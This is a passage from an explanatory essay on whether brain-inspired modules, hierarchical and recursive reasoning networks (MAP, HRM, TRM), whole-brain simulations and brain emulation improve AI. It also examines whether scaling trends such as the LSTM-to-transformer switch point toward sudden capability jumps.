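The table gives the percentage of problems solved. The middle column shows GPT-4's best result from a single prompt that included examples and sometimes worked reasoning.

| Test | GPT-4 without examples | GPT-4, best single prompt | MAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi, three disks | 11 | 50 | 74 |
| Tower of Hanoi, four disks | 2 | 5 | 24 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 0.2 | 10.6 | 27.4 |
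| Logistics | 7 | 17 | 24 |
| Four-step routes | 20 | 47 | 95 |
| Routes after the rewards change | 31 | 54 | 48 |

Mystery Blocksworld is a planning problem with arbitrary names for its objects and actions, and Logistics involves moving goods by truck and aeroplane.

Mondal and colleagues describe the result on three disks as nearly a sevenfold improvement over GPT-4 without examples. Much of that improvement came from the examples. GPT-4 solved 46% of the problems with two examples, and 50% when it also received worked reasoning and the strategy that the TaskDecomposer uses. The modules account for the rise from 50% to 74%, which is a substantial gain, although the test had only 24 problems. On routes where the rewards had changed, MAP did slightly worse than GPT-4 with examples.

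MAP made an average of 148.6 calls to GPT-4 for each three-disk problem, compared with one call for an ordinary prompt. It processed about 109,000 input tokens, roughly 83 times as many as GPT-4 with worked reasoning. A more efficient version, which stored and reused answers, averaged 42 calls and solved 77% of the problems.

The improvement depended more on what the copies of GPT-4 did than on how many calls the system made. Tree-of-thought, an earlier method that also searches among possible steps, made about 46 calls per problem and solved 6% of problems on average. Multi-agent debate, in which several copies of GPT-4 with the same job discuss a problem, solved 25%.

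In ablation tests, removing any one of three components reduced the share of three-disk problems that MAP solved. It solved 50% without the TaskDecomposer, 32% without the search and 27% without the Monitor. Without the Monitor, 31% of its moves broke the rules, while the complete system made no illegal moves.

Illegal moves do so much damage because errors accumulate. GPT-4 broke a rule on 12% of its moves when given two examples. If such errors were independent, only 0.88⁷ ≈ 41% of seven-move plans would be free of illegal moves. Without examples, GPT-4's error rate was 30%, which would reduce that share to 8%. A component that catches one kind of error can therefore greatly improve long plans, even if it adds no other ability.

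On this puzzle, plain GPT-4 with two examples solved 46%. The full MAP did better, but removing either the Monitor or the search made it do worse than plain GPT-4. This gives some support to Herd's claim that cognitive functions strengthen one another. It also suggests that dividing a task among modules can create problems that another module has to fix.

The pattern does not hold on every task. On Mystery Blocksworld, MAP used neither the search nor the TaskDecomposer because the search was too expensive, but it still solved more than twice as many problems as the best single prompt.

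MAP's modules gave GPT-4 no new mechanism. Each was GPT-4 with different instructions, and the harness made it use its existing abilities at the right moment. In that respect MAP resembles the ARC-AGI-3 harnesses that kept a model's earlier thoughts. MAP is functionally equivalent to prefrontal planning only in a weak sense, since a few lines of ordinary code could check the rules of the Tower of Hanoi as well as its Monitor does.

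Mondal and colleagues ran these tests on GPT-4 and Llama 3, when developers had not yet trained leading models to reason at length before answering. Models trained this way correct themselves as they reason, so they already do some of the Monitor's work. The experiment shows that separate modules helped models from 2023 and early 2024, but not how much such modules would add to a reasoning model.

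The researchers found that the remaining failures came from modules whose tasks required good judgement. In one run with six failures, the Actor and the Evaluator made mistakes in all six, the TaskDecomposer made mistakes in two, and the other modules made none. With better coordination, the remaining errors reflected the limits of the underlying model. The modules had little room to improve results on StrategyQA, a set of questions such as whether Aristotle owned a laptop. MAP answered 87.7% correctly, compared with 84.7% for GPT-4 with worked reasoning.

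### A slow network and a fast one

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) has a more brain-like structure inside the network. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, wanted a model that could reason through many steps in its internal activity without writing them down. They took three ideas from neuroscience: higher areas of cortex guide lower ones, higher areas work more slowly, and loops between areas refine the brain's first interpretation.

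HRM has two small transformers of identical design. The fast one, L, handles details, and the slow one, H, is supposed to plan. Each has a state, a set of numbers that it updates as it works:

at every step: fast state ← L(fast state, slow state, puzzle)

after every few fast steps: slow state ← H(slow state, fast state)

The slow state stays fixed while the fast network runs, and each slow update gives the fast network a new starting point. According to Wang and colleagues, this prevents the fast network from settling on an answer too early. In their experiments, the fast network ran twice before each slow update, and the pair went through this cycle twice.

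An outer loop repeats the two cycles up to 16 times. HRM produces a draft answer after each round and starts the next from the states both networks have reached. During training, it receives a correction after every round. These rounds let a small network carry out the equivalent of 384 layers of computation in sequence, four times as many as GPT-3.

HRM has 27 million weights, far fewer than a language model, and it was trained only on the puzzles. Each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows two or three pairs of coloured grids that follow a hidden rule, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. Wang and colleagues reported that HRM scored 40.3%, compared with 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini and 21.2% for Claude 3.7. Leading language models have since passed all three scores. HRM also solved many difficult Sudoku puzzles after training on 1,000 examples, while an ordinary transformer of the same size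 solved none.

They concluded that the hierarchy and the outer loop together more than doubled the ARC-AGI-1 score of an ordinary transformer. They changed both at once, so the comparison could not show which was responsible for the gain.

### Where the gain came from

In August 2025, ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reported an independent test in which HRM scored 32% on a hidden set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, at a total cost of $148.50, and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize called the ARC-AGI-1 score impressive for such a small model but did not consider the ARC-AGI-2 score meaningful progress.

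The researchers then replaced the slow and fast networks with an ordinary transformer that had the same number of weights, and changed nothing else. The transformer came within about five points of HRM without being tuned for the task. HRM used more computation, which may explain part of that gap. The two performed equally well with a single round of the outer loop.

Repeated refinement raised scores far more than the hierarchy did. Going from one round to two raised the score by 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled it. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) reports that the slow and fast networks raised accuracy from 35.7% to 39.0%, while repeated rounds of correction raised it from 19% to 39%. On this benchmark, refinement added about six times as many points as the hierarchy.

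Refinement helped mainly during training. When ARC Prize trained a model with up to 16 rounds of refinement and tested it with only one, it still scored more than 15 points higher than a model trained with one round. Training the model to refine its answers seems to have improved its first answer.

Two other parts of the training also contributed. When HRM solves a new grid, it receives only that grid and a code that identifies the puzzle, not the puzzle's example grids, so it must have learned the rule for that code during training. The training data therefore include the example pairs from the test puzzles, though not the answers. When ARC Prize removed all the other puzzles from training, the score fell only from 41% to 31%. HRM had mostly learned the rules of particular puzzles, and it could not attempt a puzzle whose code was missing from its training. A language model that is given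 the example pairs for the first time has a harder task, so the comparison with o3-mini favoured HRM.

The training data also contained up to 1,000 rotated, flipped or recoloured copies of each puzzle. ARC Prize found that using 300 copies gave nearly the same score, and using 30 gave a score within 4% of the maximum.

HRM, a model with 27 million weights, beat a large language model, and ARC Prize roughly reproduced its score. HRM differed from an ordinary transformer in its hierarchy, its outer loop and its learned puzzle codes, and from a language model in its training data as well. In the ablations, most of the gain came from features other than the hierarchy, so the success of the whole system was weak evidence for its most brain-like part, although a reader of the original paper could easily have credited the result to copying the cortex.

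Wang and colleagues also gave the outer loop, the part that worked, a biological motivation, citing evidence that brain rhythms regulate when learning occurs. But engineers had already used similar loops, and ARC Prize compares HRM's to the one in the Universal Transformer, an earlier design. The loop could therefore be useful for reasons other than its resemblance to the brain.

### The same puzzles without the biology

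Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, rebuilt the system without the hierarchy or the arguments from neuroscience. Her Tiny Recursive Model, or TRM, has a single network with two layers. She pointed out that HRM's slow state was simply its current draft of the answer, so there was no need to describe it as an abstract plan. TRM keeps a draft answer y and a set of working notes z, both in the form of numbers, and updates them in turn for a puzzle x:

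six times: z ← network(x, y, z)

then once: y ← network(y, z)

The same network does both jobs. It receives the puzzle only when it updates the notes, so its input indicates which job to do. TRM repeats this procedure three times per round, for up to 16 rounds.

With 7 million weights, TRM scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 40% and 5% for HRM. It also raised accuracy on hard mazes from 75% to 85%. In a series of ablations on Sudoku, *Less is More* gives the clearest account of why TRM did better.

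| Version | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| HRM | 55.0% |
| TRM | 87.4% |
| TRM with two separate networks | 82.4% |
| TRM with fewer recursions | 73.7% |
| TRM with HRM's training shortcut | 56.5% |

Replacing the training shortcut made the largest difference. When HRM learns from an error, it sends the correction back through only the last two of its six network steps. Wang and colleagues chose this method partly to save memory and partly because a brain is unlikely to learn by storing and replaying all its recent activity. They justified it with a theorem that applies once the network's state has stopped changing, but Jolicoeur-Martineau showed that HRM's state was still changing when the shortcut was applied. TRM instead sends the correction back through a complete cycle of seven steps, and this change alone raised its score from 56.5% to 87.4%.

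One of HRM's brain-like features therefore made it perform worse, at least on Sudoku. This does not show that the brain learns poorly, because the shortcut may be a bad imitation of what the brain does, and a method that works in cortex may depend on other features that HRM lacks. The result fits Gwern's observation that brain-like learning rules have at best matched backpropagation.

When Jolicoeur-Martineau doubled TRM's layers and halved its recursions, its Sudoku score fell to 79.5%, so the results do not show that bigger recursive models would be better still. With so few training puzzles, a larger network can memorise them instead of learning to solve them. HRM and TRM meet the threshold test on Sudoku, because they solved many puzzles where an ordinary transformer of similar size solved none. They provide little evidence on the slope test, since neither was trained at the size of a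 language model. They do not meet the learning test, because they do not improve with use after training.

TRM's success also has several causes. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) tested the released model and found that voting among its answers to altered copies of a puzzle added 10.75 points. The model solved nothing when given the wrong puzzle code. It reached most of its accuracy after the first step of recursion, which is consistent with ARC Prize's finding that refinement matters most during training.

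*Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) also attributes HRM's gains largely to recurrence rather than to an explicit hierarchy. TRM won first place for papers in the 2025 ARC Prize competition, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), and ARC Prize called 2025 the "Year of the Refinement Loop". Recurrence is common in the brain, so a defender of brain-like design could still argue that it deserves part of the credit. But the engineering lesson was to repeat a computation and correct it, which doesn't require separate modules modelled on brain areas.

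### Modules that learn their own jobs

MAP's designers gave every module its job in advance, but designers can also let training determine what each module does. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, asked whether modules trained this way learn to specialise without help. Training normally rewards only the final answer, so two modules might learn the same job, or one might do everything while the rest contribute nothing.

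HRM provides a small, later example in which specialisation did appear. Its two networks have the same design and start from random weights, so only their timing and connections distinguish them. Wang and colleagues measured how many independent directions the activity of each network used, with a formula called the participation ratio:

PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Each λ is the amount of variation along one direction. The ratio is 3² / 3 = 3 if the activity varies equally along three directions, and 1 if it varies along only one. Both networks had ratios near 41 before training. After training on Sudoku, the slow network had a ratio of about 90 and the fast one about 30. In the mouse cortex, the ratio is likewise higher in areas that combine information than in areas that process sensory input.

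Wang and colleagues suggest that this difference may explain HRM's success, though they stress that the evidence is only correlational. There is reason to doubt the explanation, because on the same kind of puzzle Jolicoeur-Martineau's TRM got a better result with one network doing both jobs than with two that could specialise. Networks can evidently divide up the work, and come to resemble the brain in one respect, without gaining much from it. The single network may also have benefited from having half as many weights, since it had only 1,000 puzzles to learn from.

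Designers can push specialisation further by training each module for a chosen function. AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues did this with language models in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (2025), in which the modules, called experts, correspond to networks in the brain. Removing an expert is the natural test of such a design, but it shows only whether the model depends on that expert, not whether having the expert improved the model. Suppose an ordinary model and a modular one both solve 60% of a set of mathematics problems, and removing the modular model's mathematics expert lowers its score to 20%. The modular model depends on that expert for mathematics, but it does no better with it than the ordinary model does without one.

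Removing MAP's Monitor lowered the score by 47 points, but the whole planner scored only 24 points higher than the best single prompt. A large drop after an ablation can mean that the designers moved an existing ability into the removed component. Evidence from brain injuries has the same limitation.

To find out whether brain-like specialised experts help, researchers need to compare a model that has them with an ordinary model that has the same number of weights and uses the same training data and computing power. They also need to compare it with a modular model whose experts have no assigned functions, because extra modules might help whether or not they resemble brain networks. If the specialised model outperformed both, especially by a margin that grew with scale, that would be good evidence for brain-like specialisation.

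| Part added | Gain | Ablation result | Largest scale tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning modules (MAP) | Three-disk Tower of Hanoi: 74%, against 50% for the best single prompt | 27% without the Monitor, 32% without search, 50% without subgoals | GPT-4 |
| Slow and fast networks (HRM) | ARC-AGI-1: 39.0%, against 35.7% without the hierarchy | An ordinary transformer came within about 5 points | 27 million weights |
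| Repeated refinement (HRM) | ARC-AGI-1: 39%, against 19% with a single round of correction | Restricting training to one round halved the score that eight rounds gave | 27 million weights |
| Recursion in a single network (TRM) | Sudoku: 87.4%, against 55.0% for HRM | 82.4% with two networks, 56.5% with HRM's training shortcut | 7 million weights |

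## What models of whole brains have shown

The planners and puzzle solvers described so far each copy one or two brain functions. If the benefit comes from joining many parts, a model with most of a brain's major parts should show it more clearly. Some researchers have built such models by choosing what each part does and building a network to do it. Others have wired simulated neurons together as anatomy suggests and observed how the model behaved.

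### Spaun, a model built from functions

The best-known model of the first kind is Spaun, which Eliasmith and colleagues (2012) presented in *A Large-Scale Model of the Functioning Brain*. It has 2.5 million simulated neurons that communicate by spikes, brief pulses like those of real neurons. It receives 28-by-28-pixel images and responds by moving a simulated arm with mass and length. It gets from image to movement using models of the visual cortex, the prefrontal areas that hold working memory, an area that evaluates reward, the motor cortex and the basal ganglia.

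Spaun can copy a handwritten digit, recognise it, count, repeat a list and answer questions about the list. It can learn which of three choices brings the most reward and work out a rule from examples. It can also complete patterns such as 1 2 3; 5 6 7; 3 4 ?, which resemble problems in Raven's Progressive Matrices, a standard intelligence test. It scored an adjusted 88% on such patterns. People average 89% on the corresponding Raven's problems, which make up only 5 of the 36 in that test. Spaun recognised 94% of new handwritten digits, compared with about 98% for people.

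The parts can exchange information because they all use the same kind of code. Eliasmith (2023), in *How to build a brain*, explains that the visual system compresses the 784 pixels of an image into about 50 numbers, which he calls a semantic pointer. To remember a list, Spaun binds each item to its position and adds up the results:

memory = (TWO ⊗ FIRST) + (FIVE ⊗ SECOND) + (THREE ⊗ THIRD)

The symbol ⊗ stands for circular convolution, which combines two lists of numbers into another of the same length. Spaun recovers an item by approximately undoing the binding:

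memory ⊗ FIRST⁻¹ ≈ TWO + noise

Every extra item adds noise, so long lists are harder for Spaun to recall. Like people, it remembers the beginning and end of a list best. In a test with rapidly presented digits, 17 of 22 average human scores fell within the range the model predicted.

### How the basal ganglia switch between tasks

An experimenter selects a task by showing Spaun the letter A and a number. The model of the basal ganglia then calculates how useful each possible action would be in the current state and selects the most useful one. Most actions change which areas of the cortex can send information to each other. In the list task, the basal ganglia first open the path from vision to working memory. When a question mark appears, they open the path from memory to the motor system, and the arm writes the list. Spaun can perform its tasks in any order without anyone changing the model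 between them.

Joining the parts therefore produced behaviour that none of them could produce alone, such as seeing a list, remembering it and writing it out. The same few parts also served eight tasks, so the designers did not need a separate network for each. This supports the idea that a controller like the basal ganglia can make other parts more useful.

But the designers had worked out how the parts should cooperate on each task. Eliasmith compares one of his methods to a compiler, because it turns a mathematical description of a function into a network of spiking neurons that performs it. He and his colleagues had planned what the parts did together, so it is weaker evidence for a sharp change than an unplanned ability would be. Language models that accept images can now do most of these tasks too, without a separate model of the basal ganglia.

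Spaun also learns very little, because its connections change only in the task with three choices. Eliasmith and colleagues point out that this learning does not damage the other tasks, but it affects only one small part of the model. Avoiding such damage is harder when a language model learns continually, because the same weights support almost everything the model does.

The successor, Spaun 2.0, performs 12 tasks. The doctoral thesis *Spaun 2.0* reports about 6.6 million neurons, while Eliasmith reports 6.3 million neurons and 20 billion connections. The model can sort colour pictures into 1,000 categories. According to the Foresight Institute's summary of Eliasmith's talk *How to Build a Brain*, it also adjusts when the mechanics of its arm change and can perform simple "mental gymnastics". The best sign of flexibility in the project is that some tasks consist of following instructions,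 so an experimenter can specify a new task by changing the instructions. But the designers gave the model its new functions by enlarging or improving particular parts, and a human brain has roughly 14,000 times as many neurons.

### Software modules that follow a brain's anatomy

The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, an organisation in Tokyo, uses brain anatomy to decide how to divide an AI system into modules. *Hippocampal formation-inspired probabilistic generative model* (2021) states the Initiative's central hypothesis that the brain combines modules, that machine learning can imitate each one, and that joining the imitations as the brain does would produce general intelligence at or above the human level. This is close to premises 3 and 4 of the argument for adding missing parts, but the Initiative would base the whole system on the brain's structure instead of starting from a language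 model.

One person cannot master all the relevant neuroscience, so *The whole brain architecture approach* (2021) separates the design from the programming. Researchers first draw the anatomy as a graph in which each node is a neural circuit and each arrow is a connection. They then draw a second diagram that assigns functions to the components. The second diagram must agree with the first, so if a proposed component needed information from a region that has no route to it, they would have to revise the proposal. Programmers use the finished diagram as a specification, so neuroscientists can improve it while several groups of programmers work on different modules.

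The Initiative's method has produced designs for parts of the brain, including the hippocampal model, and a plan for joining them. *A Whole Brain Probabilistic Generative Model* (2021) sets out that plan, in which every module would be a probabilistic model so that the modules could share one mathematical language. *Brain-inspired probabilistic generative model for double articulation analysis of spoken language* (2022) applies the method to how listeners find words, and the smaller sounds within them, in continuous speech.

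These papers show that people can turn anatomical findings into specifications for software. They do not test the central hypothesis, because a model of one region cannot show how many regions work together. To test it, researchers would need to join the modules, give the system tasks that no single module can do alone, and compare it with a system whose modules have the same functions but different connections. If the system with the brain's connections did no better, copying the brain's plan would not have helped, though dividing the system into modules might have.

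### A fly brain built from its wiring diagram

Scientists completed a wiring diagram, or connectome, of an adult fruit fly's brain in 2024, and Philip Shiu and colleagues used it to simulate the brain. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, describe the model in detail, though Shiu is one of that report's five authors. It has more than 127,400 neurons and over 50 million synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal. The strength of each connection follows a simple rule:

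effect of neuron A on neuron B = W × (sign of A) × (number of synapses from A to B)

The sign is +1 if A's chemical signal excites other neurons and −1 if it inhibits them. Each simulated neuron adds up its inputs, gradually loses the accumulated charge, and fires when the charge reaches a threshold. W is the same across the whole brain and was the only number the researchers had to fit. They set it so that strong activity in the sugar-sensing neurons produced about 80% of the maximum firing in a motor neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts.

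The researchers then used the model to predict the effects of activating or silencing particular neurons, and compared the predictions with experiments on real flies. The model was right on 91% of 164 predictions about feeding and grooming. It also suggested that a little-understood group of taste neurons inhibits feeding. The 91% would be more informative alongside the score of a simple guess, such as that silencing a neuron changes nothing. Still, nobody had trained the model to feed or groom, so most of the information behind its correct predictions must have come from the wiring.

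The model is greatly simplified. Its neurons fire only when stimulated, although many real neurons fire on their own. It leaves out direct electrical connections between neurons and treats dopamine as an ordinary excitatory signal, although in the brain dopamine also changes how circuits respond and learn. Schons reports in *Building Brains on a Computer* that most of the virtual brain was silent during the feeding test. The model did not fly, court a mate or learn. Evidently, a model can have a complete set of parts and still fail to produce most of what an animal does if it leaves out how those parts change one another.

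Lappalainen and colleagues combined wiring with training. They modelled about 45,000 neurons of the fly's visual system and adjusted the unknown properties of each cell type until the network could detect motion in film clips. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the model's cells came to respond much as the corresponding cells in real flies do, and ablations showed that this depended heavily on the correct wiring and on which connections were excitatory or inhibitory. This is better evidence than a match in overall behaviour because it tests whether the anatomy matters.

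### Claims about flies with bodies

A virtual fly can walk or fly without a copy of a fly's brain controlling it, so realistic movement doesn't show that the whole animal has been copied. In 2025, Vaxenburg and colleagues published a model of a fly's body with 67 segments that could walk, turn rapidly in flight and keep a steady height over uneven ground. Its controller was an artificial network that learned by imitation and reward, not a connectome. Another simulated body, NeuroMechFly, used Lappalainen's visual model when one virtual fly followed another, but that model covers only part of the brain. As of September 2025, models with realistic bodies used simple controllers compared with the best brain models, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

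With Shiu's model and these bodies, researchers can now connect a whole simulated fly brain to a virtual body. Anyone who claims to have done so needs to show how much the brain model contributes to the fly's movement. If the brain model only chooses between "walk", "turn" and "feed", and a separately trained program moves the legs, the movement is mostly evidence about the program. A useful test would be to shuffle the brain's connections but leave the program unchanged. If the fly walked just as well, the connectome would have contributed little to its walking.

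### Eighty-six billion neurons without human behaviour

Large simulations of mammal brains came well before the fly model. By 2012, researchers had reported models with a billion and 100 billion neurons, the latter about as many as a human brain has. Eliasmith said in Popular Science's *Meet Spaun, The Most Complex Simulated Brain Ever* that such models "don't actually do anything", because their activity was not tied to behaviour.

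Later models did more, but not in proportion to their size. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a simulation of the human cerebellum on Japan's K computer, with 68 billion neurons. It had about 27,000 times as many neurons as Spaun had in 2012, but the researchers tested only one behaviour, the reflex that moves the eyes to follow a moving scene. The largest simulation, at Fudan University in China, had 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses and ran on about 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs).

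| Model | Neurons | Where the wiring came from | What it reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaun | 2.5 million | Designers' account of each part | Eight tasks |
| Shiu's fly brain | 127,400 | Complete wiring diagram | Responses in feeding and grooming circuits |
| Cerebellum on the K computer | 68 billion | Average cell densities and connection patterns | Firing rates and an eye reflex |
| Fudan's human brain | 86 billion | Brain scans | Scanner signals and ratings of pictures |

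The Fudan researchers aimed to reproduce a person's brain scans. They used several kinds of scan to estimate how many neurons each small region had and how strongly regions were connected, then adjusted the model until its activity resembled that of a person looking at pictures. The simulated and real signals had a correlation of 0.75 across the cortex. The researchers then trained the model further to predict how people rated the pictures' emotional content, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.66 with the real ratings. The simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time. Schons reports that it covered about five minutes of brain activity, which would take about ten hours at the slowest speed.

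Matching a brain scan is much easier than matching a brain. The scans divided the brain into cubes 3 millimetres across. A brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres contains about 44,000 of these cubes, so each holds nearly two million neurons on average. Many different circuits could produce the same average signal, and the researchers could not tell which ones the person had. They drew connections at random within limits set by the scans. Schons also notes that the model had only about 600 synapses per neuron, a fifth to a tenth as many as a real brain.

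A person's knowledge of French depends on how particular neurons connect, and averaging over two million neurons loses that knowledge. Similarly, a language model whose weights were shuffled within each layer would keep its size and its distribution of weights but produce nonsense. The Fudan simulation had about as many neurons as a human brain, but it didn't have a human's learned connections or anything like a childhood in which to learn them. Its lack of human behaviour is therefore weak evidence against building an AI system from many brain parts, but strong evidence that adding neurons does not help much when nobody knows how to connect them.

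### What data are missing

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which matches what a brain does, from an emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes of what the brain does. By that standard, a language model trained on someone's diary is a simulation. It might imitate the writer's style perfectly and still invent a childhood memory when asked about one, because the diary does not contain enough information to reconstruct the writer's brain.

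Emulating a brain requires both a map of its connections and recordings of its neural activity. The gap between these two kinds of data grows with the size of the brain.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Most neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | Whole nervous system | About half |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, tracing unfinished | About 80% |
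| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Whole brain | Tens of thousands |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre of cortex | About a million |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre of cortex, mostly unchecked | Hundreds at most |

Even the best recordings last only minutes or hours, and most are too slow to detect individual spikes. Very few data sets contain both the wiring and the activity of the same animal. Electron microscopes, which produced nearly all of these wiring maps, show little of the chemistry that determines how strong a synapse is. A neuron's response also depends on hormones and hundreds of small signalling molecules, which most models leave out.

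The cost of mapping brains is falling quickly. Reconstructing one neuron cost about $16,500 in the original worm project and about $100 in recent work on zebrafish. Schons now thinks researchers could map a whole mouse brain in about five years for $100 million, although a 2023 estimate put the cost of checking the map alone at $7 billion or more. Zanichelli and colleagues, however, expect that nobody will ever record the activity of every neuron in a living human brain, so researchers would have to learn from small animals how a neuron's structure determines its activity and then apply those rules to people.

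Even a perfect map of a hippocampus would not show how its connections change with experience, and this gap is a harder problem for anyone who wants to copy one than the number of neurons.

### Whether partial copies could improve AI

Some people want to emulate brains to make AI safer. About 60 experts discussed the idea in Berkeley in May 2024, and Naveen Rao (2024) calls emulation a promising way to create software that shares people's aims in *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop*. A faithful copy of a decent person would presumably remain decent. Schons began his research with similar hopes but is now less certain because AI is developing so fast.

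Critics of this plan object that researchers would obtain useful pieces of a brain long before they had a whole one, such as an accurate rule for how synapses change over a day or a working copy of a small area of cortex. AI companies could put such a piece into their own systems at once, while the circuits that make people care about one another were still unknown. Machine learning makes this more likely. Researchers can train an artificial component to substitute for missing measurements, as Lappalainen's group did for the unknown properties of the neurons in its model, and it is easier to make such a component useful than to make it human.

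A brain emulation that was accurate for one minute but could not change its connections might think and speak, but like a released language model, it would form no lasting memories. The rules that govern lasting changes to connections would be much more valuable to an AI company. They are among the hardest things to measure, because mapping synapses requires dead tissue, so each brain gives only one snapshot.

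Sceptics reply that emulations will never compete with AI that engineers design for a purpose. Schons estimates that a human brain made of simple model neurons would need about 20,000 GPUs. If each GPU costs $2 an hour to rent, one emulated person would cost $40,000 an hour, even if it ran at full human speed. The same GPUs could run 1,250 copies of a language model if each copy needs 16. Much of the brain's activity serves the body, and evolution was limited to slow chemical signals that a computer does not need. Schons expects the first human brain on a computer within decades, and AI may have improved a great deal by then.

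That is a good reason to doubt that anyone will employ emulated people, but it does not answer the concern about brain-like pieces. A company that discovered a useful learning rule could run it in an ordinary network without simulating neurons. Ideas from the brain do not always work better in ordinary networks, though, as HRM's training shortcut showed. Simulated flies could help engineers find out which ideas are worth trying. Real flies learn to avoid a smell paired with an electric shock. If a model with measured wiring and measured rules for changing its synapses learned this as quickly as a fly does, engineers could test the same rules in an artificial network.

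## Whether capability trends point toward a sharp change

Most experiments with brain-like parts used models far smaller than the leading ones, so they give little evidence about what those parts would do at full scale. But public measurements have tracked the leading systems' improvement for years, through more than one change in design. A sharp change caused by a new design might appear in these measurements. They are less useful for ruling out a future sharp change, because a better design can look worse than its rivals until somebody tries it with enough computing power.

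### Why small tests can miss a better design

Suppose that two designs follow these scaling laws, where C is training computing power in arbitrary units:

error of design A = C^(−0.05)

error of design B = 2 × C^(−0.10)

| C | Error of A | Error of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.36 | 0.25 |

The curves meet where C^0.05 = 2, so C is 2²⁰, or about 1.05 million units of computing power. A researcher with only 1,000 units would probably reject B, since A reaches the same error with a single unit. At a billion units, A would need about 950 times as much computing power to match B.

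A careful researcher could find a hint of this by testing both designs at several small sizes. Between 10 and 1,000 units, B's error falls from 1.59 to 1.00, while A's falls only from 0.89 to 0.71. But real measurements are noisy, and researchers usually have less practice tuning a new design than an old one.

The effect on the overall trend depends on when developers switch from A to B. If they switch as soon as B matches A, the lowest available error starts to fall faster but does not jump. If nobody tries B until developers have a billion units of computing power, the error drops from 0.36 to 0.25 at once. With computing power growing fourfold each year, that drop would equal about five years of progress with A. The same design could therefore cause a bend or a jump in the trend, and nobody could predict the jump from the smooth trend before it.

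A smooth trend can also hide changes that have already happened. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* gives the example of induction heads, attention circuits that help a model continue a repeated pattern. They appear fairly abruptly during training, but they barely change the model's overall error and have little effect on all but a few benchmark scores.

### The switch from LSTMs to transformers

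The best historical example is the transformer, which replaced the LSTM as the standard network for language. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) compared the two kinds of network after training them on the same web text. LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as transformers did, but fell behind on later ones, probably because an LSTM has to compress all earlier tokens into a fixed-size state, while a transformer can use attention to access any of them directly.

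The shape of the transformer mattered much less. One with six very wide layers came within 3% of the error of one with 48 narrower layers. Changing how a network uses earlier input was evidently more important than rearranging its layers, which is mildly encouraging for people who want to add memory. But that change replaced a recurrent network with a transformer, which handles earlier input less like the brain does.

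Byrnes cites this comparison in *Foom & Doom 1* to argue that a new learning method would have its own curve, so today's curves cannot predict its performance. However, Kaplan and colleagues compared the networks by their number of weights, not by the computing power they used. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, made the comparison by computing power. They trained networks with about 1.6 million to 29 million weights and fitted these curves:

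transformer: error = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: error = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Here C is the number of operations in training, and 1.9 is the error that no amount of training can remove. The formulas cross near 10¹³ operations, well below the 10¹⁶ at which the fits begin, so the experiment shows the gap widening but doesn't show the crossing. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing power as a transformer to bring the removable error down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to bring it down to 2.5.

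This result counts against the view that a new architecture changes only *a* in the scaling law and never *b*. Gwern pointed out that convolutional networks and transformers have similar values of *b*, but LSTMs and transformers apparently do not. The transformer improved the slope, *b*, at least at these small sizes, even though it still learned by backpropagation.

### How much of past progress came from one change

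Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, treated the transformer as a sevenfold gain in efficiency. They estimated the total gain from better algorithms over nine years at about 20,000-fold. Because gains multiply, they compared them on a logarithmic scale, which gave the transformer a share of

log 7 / log 20,000 ≈ 20%

Gundlach and colleagues let the transformer's advantage grow with computing power. Extrapolating their curves to about 1.3 × 10²² operations, the 2023 level on the trend for notable models, they estimated that the switch from LSTMs brought a 352-fold gain, out of a total of 3,360-fold:

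log 352 / log 3,360 ≈ 72%

Another 3.7-fold gain came from correcting a mistake in how developers scaled models. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended spending most additional computing power on larger models and relatively little on more data. Other researchers showed in 2022 that model size and data should grow together. The mistake reduced efficiency only slightly at the model sizes Kaplan and colleagues measured, but the loss grew with scale.

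The 72% is uncertain because it relies on extrapolating to about 65,000 times the computing power of the largest experiments. Varying the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction gives a total gain between 485-fold and 35,860-fold. Large LSTMs might also do better than the fitted curve suggests, because researchers have spent little effort tuning them. Even so, the transition remained the largest contributor across the reasonable variations that Gundlach and colleagues tried.

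They also found that the improvements overlapped. Combining the changes they tested, including the switch to transformers, made a small model 7.9 times more efficient, whereas multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7 times. Herd, by contrast, expects added cognitive functions to strengthen one another. Most of the tested changes were to details of the network and its training, so the result doesn't test his claim directly, but it shows that gains measured separately may not multiply.

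In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes estimates that, apart from the transformer and the scaling correction, better learning algorithms have made training only about ten times more efficient since 2018. He takes this as mild evidence that researchers quickly get close to the limit of any one approach. If so, a new method would need little further work after its first success, and progress would be sudden.

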